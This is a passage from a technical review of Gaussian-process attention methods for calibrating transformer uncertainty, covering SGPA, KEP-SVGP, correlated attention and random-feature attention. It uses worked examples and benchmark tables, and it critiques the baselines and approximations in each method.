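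3. Compute the mean and variance from the two formulas above.
4. Draw standard Gaussian noise, multiply it by the standard deviation and add it to the mean.
5. Join the heads' outputs, apply a final projection and pass the result on.

The final layer turns each sample into class probabilities. The prediction is the average of these probabilities over several full passes. If different samples from an early layer lead later layers to different classes, the average has lower confidence than a typical sample.

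Chen and Li describe SGPA as a sparse approximation to a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes where each takes the previous one's output as its input. The variance can't be passed between layers by formula, because a Gaussian input to a nonlinear kernel doesn't produce a Gaussian output. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2017) solved this with sampling, which avoids assuming that the layers are independent or that their outputs are Gaussian. The noise in step 4 doesn't depend on any parameter, so ordinary gradient descent can train the means and variances through the samples. The training objective is the average log-probability of the labels minus a KL penalty for each head in each layer.

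The feed-forward networks between the attention blocks still have fixed weights. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that these deterministic steps disrupt the flow of uncertainty. The samples do carry uncertainty through the feed-forward networks, since different inputs give different outputs, but SGPA cannot represent uncertainty about the networks' own weights. Dao and colleagues also say that treating each attention block as a separate Gaussian process ignores correlations between blocks that pretraining has established.

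Feature collapse is also possible, because nothing forces the earlier layers to keep dissimilar inputs apart. Chen and Li leave adding a constraint, like SNGP's limits on the weights, to future work.

### Results on familiar data

Chen and Li tested SGPA on image classification (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), two text tasks, and predicting a numerical property of molecules from their graphs. The text tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive or negative (IMDB). The transformers had between one and eight layers, and all started from random weights. Most results are averages over five training runs.

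The baselines included Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and the same networks with kernel attention but no variance. They also included mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to every weight. Where a task had a validation set, Chen and Li also fitted a temperature on it.

On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the ECE was 0.208 for kernel attention, 0.136 after temperature scaling and 0.059 for SGPA. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a Gaussian process inside attention can improve calibration more than temperature scaling.

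But the temperature-scaled figure is surprisingly high. Guo and colleagues got ECEs of 1% to 2% from temperature scaling on data like the calibration set, and these test images come from the same distribution as the validation images. With two classes, the temperature with the lowest NLL makes the average of

(gap between the logits) × (confidence − 1 if right, confidence − 0 if wrong)

equal to zero on the validation set. A two-class model therefore can't remain overconfident across the board at that temperature. A similar condition holds with ten classes. An average error of nearly 14 points would require large errors in opposite directions at different confidence levels, a fit that stopped too early, or an unusual definition of the ECE.

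With data augmentation, however, ordinary softmax attention reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for SGPA, which therefore made 38% more mistakes. But SGPA's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely, with an ECE of 0.009 against 0.153. Temperature scaling could lower the ordinary network's ECE without losing any accuracy, so SGPA's better calibration may not justify the extra mistakes.

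The ECE of 0.153 is also too high to come from overconfidence alone if it covers only the top class. A network that is right 89.0% of the time can be overconfident by at most 11 points on average, because its confidence can't exceed 100%, so much of the 0.153 would have to come from underconfidence. But the ECE may be defined differently. *Sparse Gaussian Process Attention* (Chen and Li, 2023), the code published with the paper, notes that the reported ECEs compare probabilities with labels for all the classes. Methods that share a definition can still be ranked, but their ECEs are hard to compare with those from other papers.

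On CIFAR-100 with augmentation, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than SGPA (0.030 against 0.036), but the difference is small enough to call a tie. Most people who train image classifiers use augmentation, so this result is more relevant to practice than the one on unaugmented CIFAR-10. Here SGPA had no calibration advantage over temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second.

On the text tasks, SGPA was better calibrated than the uncorrected network and about as accurate, with slightly higher accuracy on IMDB. The Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error on CoLA but was worse calibrated than the uncorrected network on IMDB. Mean-field variational inference often had the lowest calibration error, but Chen and Li discount it because it underfitted badly, and even an uninformative model can have a low ECE. By the same standard, SGPA's four-point loss of accuracy on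 augmented CIFAR-10 should count against it.

Deep ensembles were more accurate than any single model. An ensemble of SGPA transformers was about as accurate as an ordinary ensemble and better calibrated.

All the image models had low accuracy by the standards of the field. The Wide ResNet in the SNGP experiments classified 79.0% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly without special augmentation, slightly more than SGPA did on clean images when trained without augmentation. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks to do well when trained from random weights, and CIFAR-10 is small. A network that has badly overfitted a small dataset has a lot of overconfidence that a Gaussian process can remove, so the gain from using one could be smaller on a well-trained network.

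### Results on shifted data

For corrupted images, Chen and Li used CIFAR-10-C and its CIFAR-100 counterpart, and for text they used CoLA sentences from sources outside the training data. On CIFAR-10-C, SGPA was better calibrated than the uncorrected network, Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP and the Laplace approximation, without a loss of accuracy. Mean-field variational inference had even lower calibration errors, but it was less accurate, especially under light corruption. On the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the Laplace approximation had the best ECE and NLL.

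The results on the new CoLA sentences were similar. SGPA had a lower NLL and lower calibration errors than the uncorrected network, dropout and SNGP. The Laplace approximation and mean-field variational inference were better calibrated than SGPA but predicted less accurately.

SGPA also did better than the uncorrected network at detecting images from datasets it wasn't trained on. Chen and Li trained on each of the two CIFAR datasets in turn and tested against the other one, photographs of house numbers, and a small version of ImageNet, for six tests in all. They scored each image by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. But when Dao and colleagues retested SGPA, it was worse than an ordinary vision transformer at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

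None of the tests on shifted or foreign data include temperature scaling. Chen and Li left it out because, they say, it is meant to calibrate a model only on data from the original distribution. That describes its assumptions fairly but doesn't justify omitting it as a baseline. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that temperature scaling helps considerably on corrupted images. The models with fitted temperatures already existed, so testing them on corrupted images would have been easy.

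Without that comparison, two explanations remain possible. SGPA may lower its confidence specifically on corrupted images because they differ from its training data. Or it may be less confident on all images, in which case a higher temperature would have had the same effect.

### Training time and pretrained models

One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 139 seconds with SGPA, about 4.5 times the 31 seconds it took with the standard network. In the same time, one could train four standard networks and average their probabilities. That ensemble would be a natural comparison and would probably be more accurate than a single SGPA model. SGPA needs less storage than four networks, but it loses part of its advantage at prediction time because each prediction requires several samples.

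The larger obstacle is that SGPA can't start from a pretrained transformer. Models such as BERT and the Vision Transformer learned their weights with softmax attention and separate projections for queries and keys. Replacing these with an unnormalised symmetric kernel changes the output of every attention block, so later layers receive inputs they weren't trained to handle. The remedy would be to pretrain a transformer with SGPA from the beginning. Chen and Li say they lacked the resources to do this, although they expect that pretraining might improve their method as it does ordinary transformers.

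A user who chooses SGPA therefore gives up pretraining, which may improve calibration more than the Gaussian process does. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining mattered more than the choice of calibrator under distribution shift. A user can instead add a last-layer Gaussian process during fine-tuning and keep the benefits of pretraining.

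## Gaussian process attention with separate queries and keys

Chen and Li gave queries and keys the same projection because a Gaussian process needs a symmetric kernel. Ordinary attention has no such symmetry. Suppose that in a sequence of two tokens, the first gives 0.8 of its attention to itself and 0.2 to the second, while the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. With one row per token and a semicolon between rows, the attention matrix is

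K = (0.8, 0.2; 0.6, 0.4)

The two off-diagonal entries, 0.2 and 0.6, differ, so K can't be a table of covariances.

Two groups have found ways to keep separate query and key projections. Chen and colleagues derive two symmetric kernels from the attention matrix and give each its own sparse Gaussian process, a method they call KEP-SVGP ("kernel-eigen pair sparse variational Gaussian process"). Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, derive a query process and a key process from one hidden Gaussian process. Tsai and colleagues found that sharing the projection reduces accuracy very little, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to use either method. Better calibration or less computation would be a stronger one.

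### Two symmetric kernels from one matrix

Multiplying a matrix by its transpose always gives a valid table of covariances. One can do this in two orders:

KKᵀ = (0.68, 0.56; 0.56, 0.52)

KᵀK = (1.00, 0.40; 0.40, 0.20)

An entry of KKᵀ is large if two tokens attend to the same tokens, and an entry of KᵀK is large if the same tokens attend to both. KEP-SVGP uses both products because each loses information that the other keeps.

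The singular value decomposition connects the two by factoring the attention matrix as K = H_e Λ H_rᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. The columns of H_e and H_r are the singular vectors, which are patterns of weights over the tokens. The columns of H_e are also the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, and those of H_r are the eigenvectors of KᵀK. Both products have the squared singular values as eigenvalues. In the example, the squared singular values are 1.17 and 0.034, so a single pattern accounts for 97% of their sum.

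An ordinary sparse Gaussian process summarises the function by its values at M inducing points, and predictions require the inverse of an M × M matrix. KEP-SVGP summarises the function by s weighted sums of its values over all the tokens, with the singular vectors as the weights. Before any training, these sums are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix, Λ², is diagonal and can be inverted by taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry. In the example, 1.17 becomes 0.86 and 0.034 becomes 29. With s = 10, inversion takes ten divisions, while inverting a full 10 × 10 matrix takes on the order of 1,000 steps.

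The larger saving comes from never computing the attention matrix, since inverting a 10 × 10 matrix takes little compute. The network learns weights that turn each token's query and key directly into s numbers, which should equal the singular vectors multiplied by the singular values. In the experiments, the underlying similarity is the cosine between query and key instead of the softmax score. The compute needed for the posterior grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while for decoupled SGPA it grows with the square of that number.

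*A Reproduction Study* (2025) points out that ordinary attention doesn't guarantee that its value vectors align with the leading singular vectors. Chen and colleagues therefore train with an extra loss that is zero at the correct decomposition. This loss is also zero when all the projection weights are zero, so a low loss doesn't prove that the decomposition is right. The singular values are trained weights too, so every sequence shares them even though each has its own attention matrix. The extra loss does help. When Chen and colleagues cut its weight from 10 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.6% and the ECE rose from 10.7% to 13.1%.

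The two processes share their fitted means and covariances. The model draws a sample from each, then concatenates the samples for images or adds them for text, where sequences vary in length. By default, only the last attention layer works this way. The earlier layers are deterministic, so feature collapse is as much of a risk as with SNGP, and KEP-SVGP does not limit the weights to prevent it.

### The missing variance

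For the process on KKᵀ, write H for the s leading singular vectors, m for the fitted means of the weighted sums and S for their fitted covariance. The sparse Gaussian process then has

mean = H m

covariance = (KKᵀ − HΛ²Hᵀ) + H S Hᵀ

The term in brackets is the part of the prior covariance that the s retained patterns do not explain. Chen and colleagues drop it and keep only H S Hᵀ.

The residual term makes the variance grow away from the data. In the earlier SGPA example with one global inducing point, the variance was 1 − 0.9c², where c is the kernel value between an input and that point. This is the sum of the residual term, 1 − c², and a fitted term, 0.1c². Without the residual term, the variance would be 0.1c², which shrinks away from the data.

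| Distance from the inducing point | Full variance | Variance without the residual term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the residual term, the variance is highest at the inducing point and approaches zero far from it, which is the opposite of how a Gaussian process should behave. The same thing happens in KEP-SVGP, which uses patterns in place of points. If a token's query has no component along the retained directions, its mean and variance are both zero, whereas the full formula would give it all of its prior variance.

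The approximation is justified because attention matrices are close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns reproduce them almost completely. By the Eckart–Young theorem, HΛ²Hᵀ is the best possible approximation of rank s. Chen and colleagues found that in a standard two-layer transformer trained on CoLA, the five leading singular vectors explained more than 95% of the variance of the attention matrix in both layers. In KEP-SVGP, they explained even more. The first layer was further from low-rank than the second, which may be why the method works best when applied only to the last layer.

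A remainder that is small on average can still be large for particular tokens. Suppose an image has 64 patches with equal prior variance. Three of them could lie entirely outside the retained directions, and those directions would still explain 95% of the total variance. Those three patches might be the unfamiliar ones, about which the model should be most uncertain.

The remainder is also small only relative to the prior. If the prior variance averages 1 per token, and training reduces the retained patterns' share from 0.95 to 0.095, the dropped 0.05 would have been about a third of the final variance. A proper test of the simplification would compare the full and reduced variances on corrupted images. The CoLA check covers only the attention matrix of a text model with s = 5, while the image models use s = 10 and have seven layers.

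### Calibration on familiar data

Chen and colleagues trained all their models from random weights on the four classification datasets that Chen and Li had used. Besides the usual baselines, they tested stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SV-DKL), which adds a sparse Gaussian process to the end of a trained network and then fine-tunes both. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over five runs for the single models. They left SGPA out of the CIFAR comparisons because with seven layers it needed too much time and memory.

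| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 12.9 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.5 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 19.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.5 | 38.0 | 19.1 | 2.5 |
| SV-DKL | 11.3 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| SGPA | – | – | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| KEP-SVGP | 10.6 | 27.8 | 3.7 | 15.9 |
| Ensemble of five standard transformers | 10.0 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 22.8 |
| Ensemble of five KEP-SVGP models | 8.2 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 15.0 |

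KEP-SVGP improved on the standard transformer on all four datasets, but temperature scaling was better calibrated on three of them. The exception is CoLA, where the temperature seems to be badly fitted. The task has two classes, so a very high temperature gives each class a probability of about 0.5 and every sentence an NLL of about 0.69. The best temperature can't give a higher NLL than that on the data used to fit it. Yet the temperature-scaled model had a test NLL of 0.87, which suggests that the fit was incomplete or that the fitting data differed from the test sentences.

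The CIFAR-10 results raise a similar doubt. The Laplace approximation started from the same trained networks and had nearly the same accuracy, but its ECE was 1.5% and its NLL 0.51, compared with 9.5% and 0.67 for temperature scaling. A better-fitted temperature could probably have closed much of this gap. The Laplace approximation wasn't reliable either, and made calibration much worse on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. SV-DKL's excellent result on CIFAR-100 also looks unreliable, because Dao and colleagues measured an ECE of 25.5% for SV-DKL in their own experiments.

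The clearer gain from KEP-SVGP is in accuracy, where it was the best single model on every dataset. It classified 84.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the standard transformer, and 55.0% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 52.8%. On CoLA, Chen and colleagues measured the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between predicted and true labels, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. KEP-SVGP scored 30.5, compared with 26.9 for the standard transformer.

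They also measured failure prediction, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating the two was 0.872 for KEP-SVGP, 0.867 for the Laplace approximation and 0.862 for the standard transformer. On CIFAR-100, KEP-SVGP scored 0.817, slightly below the standard transformer's 0.820. KEP-SVGP reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve on all four datasets, for example from 0.043 to 0.035 on CIFAR-10. This area averages the error rate on the answers kept at each confidence cut-off. Part of the gain comes from accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower error rate at most cut-offs even if it ranks its answers no better.

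An experiment on CoLA tested whether using both kernels works better than using one. With KEP-SVGP in both layers, the ECE was 16.1% using both processes, 21.9% using only the process on KKᵀ, and 19.0% using only the one on KᵀK. The MCC changed less, from 28.7 and 28.1 with a single process to 29.3 with both. These results support using both processes, although they come from one small dataset and the single-process versions still keep separate queries and keys.

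Dao and colleagues compared using KEP-SVGP in only the last attention block with using it in every block. On CIFAR-10, using it in every block lowered the ECE from 10.9% to 7.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 82.7%, below the standard transformer's 83.8%. It improved both measures on CIFAR-100 and made both worse on IMDB. They found that with KEP-SVGP in every block, the first layer's features soon lost their correlation with those of later layers. They attribute the loss of accuracy to this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose on CIFAR-100.

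### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

On CIFAR-10-C, KEP-SVGP had an ECE of 22.0%, compared with 24.8% for the standard transformer and 6.9% for the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation's accuracy was 69.2%, the same as the standard transformer's and only half a point below KEP-SVGP's, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' argument that it loses accuracy in exchange for better calibration. Their argument fits CIFAR-100-C better, where the Laplace approximation lost 1.2 points of accuracy. SV-DKL did best there, with an ECE of 19.5% against 37.8% for KEP-SVGP, and it was slightly more accurate too.

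If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, KEP-SVGP's average confidence would be about 95% on clean images and 92% on corrupted ones. Its accuracy fell by 15 points, so its confidence fell only about a quarter as much. The standard transformer's confidence would have fallen by about 2.5 points, so the Gaussian processes would have lowered confidence by roughly one point more. A variance that doesn't grow as inputs become less familiar would produce this result, but no experiment restores the missing term to test whether its absence is the cause.

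Chen and colleagues left temperature scaling out of these tests for the same reason that Chen and Li did, so it is again unclear whether the method responds to corruption better than a fixed correction would.

Detection of foreign images went better. The table gives the AUROC. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

| Training data | Foreign images | Standard | Laplace | KEP-SVGP |
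|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.757 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.782 |

KEP-SVGP beat the standard transformer in five of the six tests. The Laplace approximation did worse than the standard transformer in all six, even with the CIFAR-10 models it had calibrated well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the leading patterns capture informative features and filter out noise. That explanation is more about the features than the variance, and it would also explain the higher accuracy.

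The advantage on LSUN did not appear when Dao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test. KEP-SVGP in the last block scored 0.856 and the standard transformer 0.884. On house numbers, KEP-SVGP scored 0.753 with a standard error of 0.19 over five runs, so at least some of the runs must have performed very badly.

### Training time and post-hoc calibration

KEP-SVGP's most convincing advantage over SGPA is speed. Chen and colleagues timed both methods on the architectures that Chen and Li had used. The table shows how many seconds each method took for one pass through the training data.

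| Data | Standard transformer | SGPA | KEP-SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 137 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 288 | 32 |
| IMDB | 17 | 1,662 | 32 |
| CoLA | 23 | 28 | 24 |

KEP-SVGP is faster partly because it replaces only the last attention layer, while SGPA replaces all of them. But KEP-SVGP was still 51 times faster on IMDB, where the model has just one layer. The film reviews are up to 512 tokens long, so computation that grows with the square of the length matters more. The extra speed did not hurt predictions on CIFAR-10, where KEP-SVGP had an NLL of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for SGPA and 1.34 for the standard transformer, at almost equal accuracy.

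An appendix reports results for KEP-SVGP combined with post-hoc methods, which is close to the fair test proposed in the background section. On IMDB, temperature scaling reduced KEP-SVGP's ECE from 3.7% to 1.2%, compared with 1.1% for the temperature-scaled standard transformer. KEP-SVGP still had a slightly lower NLL (0.273 against 0.289) and was 0.8 points more accurate.

On CoLA, the Laplace approximation reduced KEP-SVGP's ECE from 15.9% to 5.8%, but it reduced the standard transformer's ECE to 2.5%. KEP-SVGP again had a slightly better NLL, at 0.578 against 0.594. After post-hoc correction, KEP-SVGP had no calibration advantage in either test, and its better NLL probably reflects its better accuracy. Chen and colleagues report no results for KEP-SVGP with post-hoc correction on the image datasets.

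### Two processes from one hidden process

Bui and colleagues avoid the symmetry requirement by giving each token two positions in the same hidden space, one for its query and one for its key. They model a hidden function on this space with a single Gaussian process that has a fixed RBF kernel. The query process evaluates the function at a token's query position, the key process evaluates it at the key position, and each multiplies the result by its own scale.

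Suppose the hidden space is a line and both scales are 1. Token A has its query at 0 and its key at 2, while token B has its query at 1 and its key at 0. A's query and B's key are at the same position, so their values have a covariance of 1. B's query and A's key are 1 apart, so their values have a covariance of 0.61. A can therefore attend more strongly to B than B attends to A. The full table of covariances between all four values is still symmetric, but the attention weights come from the block that pairs queries with keys, which doesn't have to be symmetric.

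The method predicts the query values in three steps:

1. Treat a list of numbers z, computed from the tokens' values, as noisy observations of the key process.
2. Use them to predict the hidden function at a set of latent points, one per token, whose positions come from another learned projection.
3. Use the function's values at the latent points to predict the query process.

With o for the latent points and σ² for the noise variance, the mean is

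mean = K_qo (K_oo + σ²I)⁻¹ K_ok (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ z

If z = (K_kk + σ²I) v, where v contains the attention values, the last inverse cancels and the output is a weight matrix multiplied by v, as in kernel attention. The remaining matrices, K_qo and K_ok, can use different projections.

The detour through the latent points is unnecessary in principle. Bui and colleagues state that the query and key values are not jointly Gaussian, which would rule out predicting one from the other directly. But all of these values come from the same hidden Gaussian process, so they are jointly Gaussian by definition. The direct prediction is

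mean = K_qk (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ z

With the same choice of z, this reduces to K_qk v, which is kernel attention with separate projections, and the usual formula gives an exact variance.

The latent points in effect act as inducing points, and they can also lose information. Suppose a query and a key are both at 0, the only latent point is at 1 and there is no noise. The query and key values are then identical, so the direct method gives an attention weight of 1 and a variance of 0. Going through the latent point instead gives a weight of 0.37 and a variance of 0.86.

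### A loss meant to reward certainty

Bui and colleagues try to favour low uncertainty by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the negative joint log-probability of the attention outputs and inputs, multiplied by a weight α. It is low when the outputs and inputs fit each other well under the model, because their joint probability is then high.

The calculation of this probability contains an error. Given the values z_o at the latent points, the method treats the query values z_q and key values z_k as independent, so the joint probability is an average over z_o of a product. The paper then splits it as follows:

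log E[p(z_q | z_o) p(z_k | z_o)] = log E[p(z_q | z_o)] + log E[p(z_k | z_o)]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and here both depend on the same z_o. The right-hand side is log p(z_q) + log p(z_k), which equals the joint log-probability only if the query and key processes are independent. If they were independent, the keys would carry no information about the queries and the attention weights would all be zero.

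For example, let one query value and one key value each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9.

| Query value | Key value | Joint log-density | Sum of separate log-densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −11.0 | −2.8 |

The joint density is much higher for the pair that agrees, but the sum is the same for both pairs, so the regulariser can't reward a good fit between inputs and outputs. It measures how plausible each set of values is separately, and mostly penalises large values.

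The paper's Appendix A moves further from the original aim. Each term is the logarithm of an average, which is hard to compute, so Bui and colleagues replace it with the average of the logarithm, a lower bound. They draw the latent values for this average from the prior, without using the keys. For one query with a prior variance of 1, an output y and no noise, let t be the share of the query's variance that the latent points explain. The penalty is then, up to a constant,

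½ [(y² + t)/(1 − t) + log(1 − t)]

The regulariser increases with the size of the output and with t. For an output of 1, it is 0.5 if the latent points explain nothing about the query and 8.3 if they explain 90% of its variance. It therefore pushes the latent points to be less informative about the queries, which raises the variance of the prediction. A little noise barely changes this. The classification loss has the opposite effect, because attention would be useless without informative latent points.

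So the regulariser does not reward certainty, but it may still improve calibration. Smaller attention outputs probably lead to less extreme logits and lower confidence, much as a higher temperature does. In the published algorithm, each block passes only its mean to the next. An appendix derives the variance, but the algorithm does not propagate it through random samples the way SGPA does. Any improvement in calibration could therefore come mainly from the regulariser's effect on training rather than from the Gaussian process's variance.

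### The sparse version

The full method inverts two matrices with one row per token, so its computation grows with the cube of the sequence length. Bui and colleagues reduce this with two small sets of inducing points, one for each prediction step. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 64 tokens, they use 16 points. The sparse version took about as long to train as SGPA and used less memory. Mahfoozi and colleagues later built a version with random features, whose computation grows linearly with sequence length.

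The sparse version uses an older approximation, the deterministic training conditional, which treats the function as fully determined by its values at the inducing points. It replaces the residual variance, which should grow with distance from those points, with a constant noise variance σ². Far from the inducing points, the variance therefore falls to σ², which is 0.01 in the image experiments and 0.25 in the CoLA experiments. KEP-SVGP's variance falls to zero there, so both methods reduce computation but lose the growth in variance.

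### Results for correlated attention

Bui and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights. They trained the image models using ordinary kernel attention with separate projections for 200 passes through the data, then switched to the correlated version for another 400. The table gives averages over all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
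| Kernel attention, shared projection | 59.9% | 2.59 | 0.292 |
| Kernel attention, separate projections | 60.3% | 2.88 | 0.304 |
| SGPA | 59.7% | 2.63 | 0.487 |
| Correlated attention | 58.6% | 1.52 | 0.192 |
| Sparse correlated attention | 61.7% | 1.79 | 0.249 |

Both correlated versions were much better calibrated than the others, and only they had an NLL below 2.30, the value that assigning every class the same probability would give. The sparse version had the highest accuracy but a worse NLL and ECE than the full one. Separate projections alone made little difference to kernel attention, so the improvement must come from the rest of the method, perhaps mainly from the penalty.

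SGPA's ECE of 48.7 points is suspiciously high. At an accuracy of 59.7%, overconfidence can account for at most 40.3 of those points. The figure also conflicts with Chen and Li's finding that SGPA is better calibrated than kernel attention on these images. The comparison with kernel attention is a safer way to judge the method, though it also lacks temperature scaling.

On CIFAR-100-C, correlated attention was slightly less accurate than SGPA (32.0% against 33.1%), but its NLL was about half as high (3.80 against 7.76). Assigning equal probability to all 100 classes would give an NLL of 4.61, which is lower than SGPA's.

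The CoLA results are less favourable. The table compares sentences from the original sources with sentences from new ones.

| Method | MCC, original | NLL, original | ECE, original | MCC, new | NLL, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA | 28.8 | 0.84 | 0.257 | 22.5 | 0.88 | 0.271 |
| Correlated attention | 26.5 | 0.77 | 0.236 | 27.0 | 0.75 | 0.230 |
| Sparse correlated attention | 27.7 | 2.25 | 0.293 | 25.4 | 2.24 | 0.306 |

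Correlated attention was better calibrated than SGPA on both sets and predicted better on the new sentences but worse on the original ones. The sparse version had by far the worst NLL, nearly three times that of the full version, so it must have made many mistakes with very high confidence. It also had the highest ECE on both sets.

All three methods answered better than chance, as measured by MCC, but their probabilities scored worse than giving both answers a probability of 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.69. A high enough temperature would have lowered each method's NLL to about 0.69 without changing any answers.

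Bui and colleagues tested only the sparse version of correlated attention on detecting out-of-distribution images, using four datasets and four uncertainty scores. Averaged over the scores, the AUROC was 0.71 for sparse correlated attention, 0.70 for both SGPA and kernel attention with separate projections, and 0.69 for kernel attention with a shared projection. The AUROC varied far more with the choice of score. For sparse correlated attention, it was 0.69 with the highest class probability and 0.78 with the energy of the logits, which any trained classifier can provide without a Gaussian process.

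## Random-feature Gaussian process attention

SGPA's computation grows quadratically with sequence length. Mahfoozi and colleagues make the growth linear with RFF-GPA, which approximates the attention kernel using random Fourier features, which SNGP also uses on the last layer. The growth stays linear only if the number of features does not increase with sequence length, and a Gaussian process with too few features can assign almost no uncertainty to any prediction.

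### How random features replace a kernel

The RBF kernel is an average of cosines. In one dimension with a length scale of 1, if one draws frequencies ω from a standard Gaussian, the average of cos(ω(x − x′)) over all of them is exactly exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Random Fourier features replace this average with one over a small sample of frequencies. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the sample average is a dot product between two lists of numbers, one computed from each input. With M/2 frequencies, the list for x has M entries:

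φ(x) = √(2/M) × (cos ω₁x, sin ω₁x, cos ω₂x, sin ω₂x, …)

If M is 4 and the two frequencies are 0.5 and 1.2, the approximate kernel value for two tokens at distance 1 is (cos 0.5 + cos 1.2)/2 = 0.62, close to the true 0.61. At distance 3 the approximation gives −0.41, but the true value is close to zero, at 0.01. The error is large because two cosines are too few to cancel out at that distance.

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, derive the size of this error. With M features, its variance is about 1/M for distant points. RFF-GPA uses 64 features per attention head, so its similarity estimate for two unrelated tokens is typically off by about 0.125 in either direction. That is four times the typical error with SNGP's 1,024 features.

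RFF-GPA also learns the mean and spread of the frequency distribution. If the mean is zero, the result is an RBF kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension. A nonzero mean μ multiplies that kernel by cos(μ·(x − x′)), so similarity can rise and fall with distance and become negative.

### A smaller matrix to invert

RFF-GPA treats attention as ordinary Gaussian process regression inside a single sequence. The keys are the training inputs, the values v are their noisy outputs, and the queries are the new inputs:

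mean = K_qk (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ v

variance = K_qq − K_qk (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ K_kq

SGPA leaves the inverse in the mean implicit, but random-feature Gaussian process attention applies it to the values, which fixes the scale problem of unnormalised kernel attention. With 60 identical patches of sky and a noise variance σ² of 0.1, the output is 60/60.1 times the patches' shared value, whereas unnormalised kernel attention would give 60 times that value.

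For a sequence of L tokens, K_kk is an L × L matrix. Let Φ be the L × M table of the keys' features, so that K_kk is approximately ΦΦᵀ. The Woodbury identity then gives

(ΦΦᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ = I/σ² − Φ (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ Φᵀ/σ⁴

The matrix inverted on the right is only M × M. For example, suppose two tokens each have a single feature equal to 1, and σ² is 0.1. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix (1.1, 1; 1, 1.1) directly gives 5.24 on the diagonal and −4.76 off it. The identity needs only the reciprocal of 1 + 2/0.1 = 21 and gives the same entries, 10 − 100/21 and −100/21.

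After substitution, the formulas for a query with features φ simplify to

mean = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹ Φᵀ v

variance = σ² φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹ φ

Computing ΦᵀΦ takes the most work, about LM² steps. With 64 features, that is about 1 million steps for 256 tokens, compared with 17 million for L³. For 4,096 tokens and the same number of features, it is 17 million, compared with 69 billion. The Woodbury identity is exact, so any error in the variance comes from replacing the kernel with features.

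### Sampling frequencies and outputs

Training uses random samples at two points in each attention block:

1. Compute the queries, keys and values.
2. Draw a set of frequencies from the learned Gaussian distribution, and compute the features of the queries and keys.
3. Compute each token's mean and variance from the two formulas above.
4. Draw the attention output from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and pass it on.

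Gradient descent then adjusts the projections, the noise variance σ², and the mean and spread of the frequencies to raise the average log-probability of the training labels. Because the approximate posterior over frequencies equals their prior, the evidence lower bound has no KL penalty. Mahfoozi and colleagues found that a more flexible posterior usually collapsed to the prior and made training less stable.

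Removing the penalty eliminates the probable cause of standard SGPA's underfitting, but the objective now measures only how well the model fits the labels. A network that classifies its training data almost perfectly can often improve this fit further by shrinking σ², which reduces the noise in the attention outputs, and no other term in the objective counteracts this.

### Uncertainty within one sequence

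The "training data" of this Gaussian process are the other tokens in the same sequence. Unlike decoupled SGPA, RFF-GPA has no global points learned from the whole dataset. Its variance therefore measures how unusual a patch is within its own image, which may differ from how unusual the image is within the dataset.

RFF-GPA also uses the same projection for queries and keys, so every query coincides with its own key. Even an exact Gaussian process then has low variance at every query. For a token unlike any other in its sequence, the variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), or 0.091 if σ² is 0.1. If all 256 patches are identical, it drops to 0.0004. Under this formula, a corruption that makes patches more alike, such as heavy blur or fog, could make the attention outputs more certain, although learned features and position information may prevent this.

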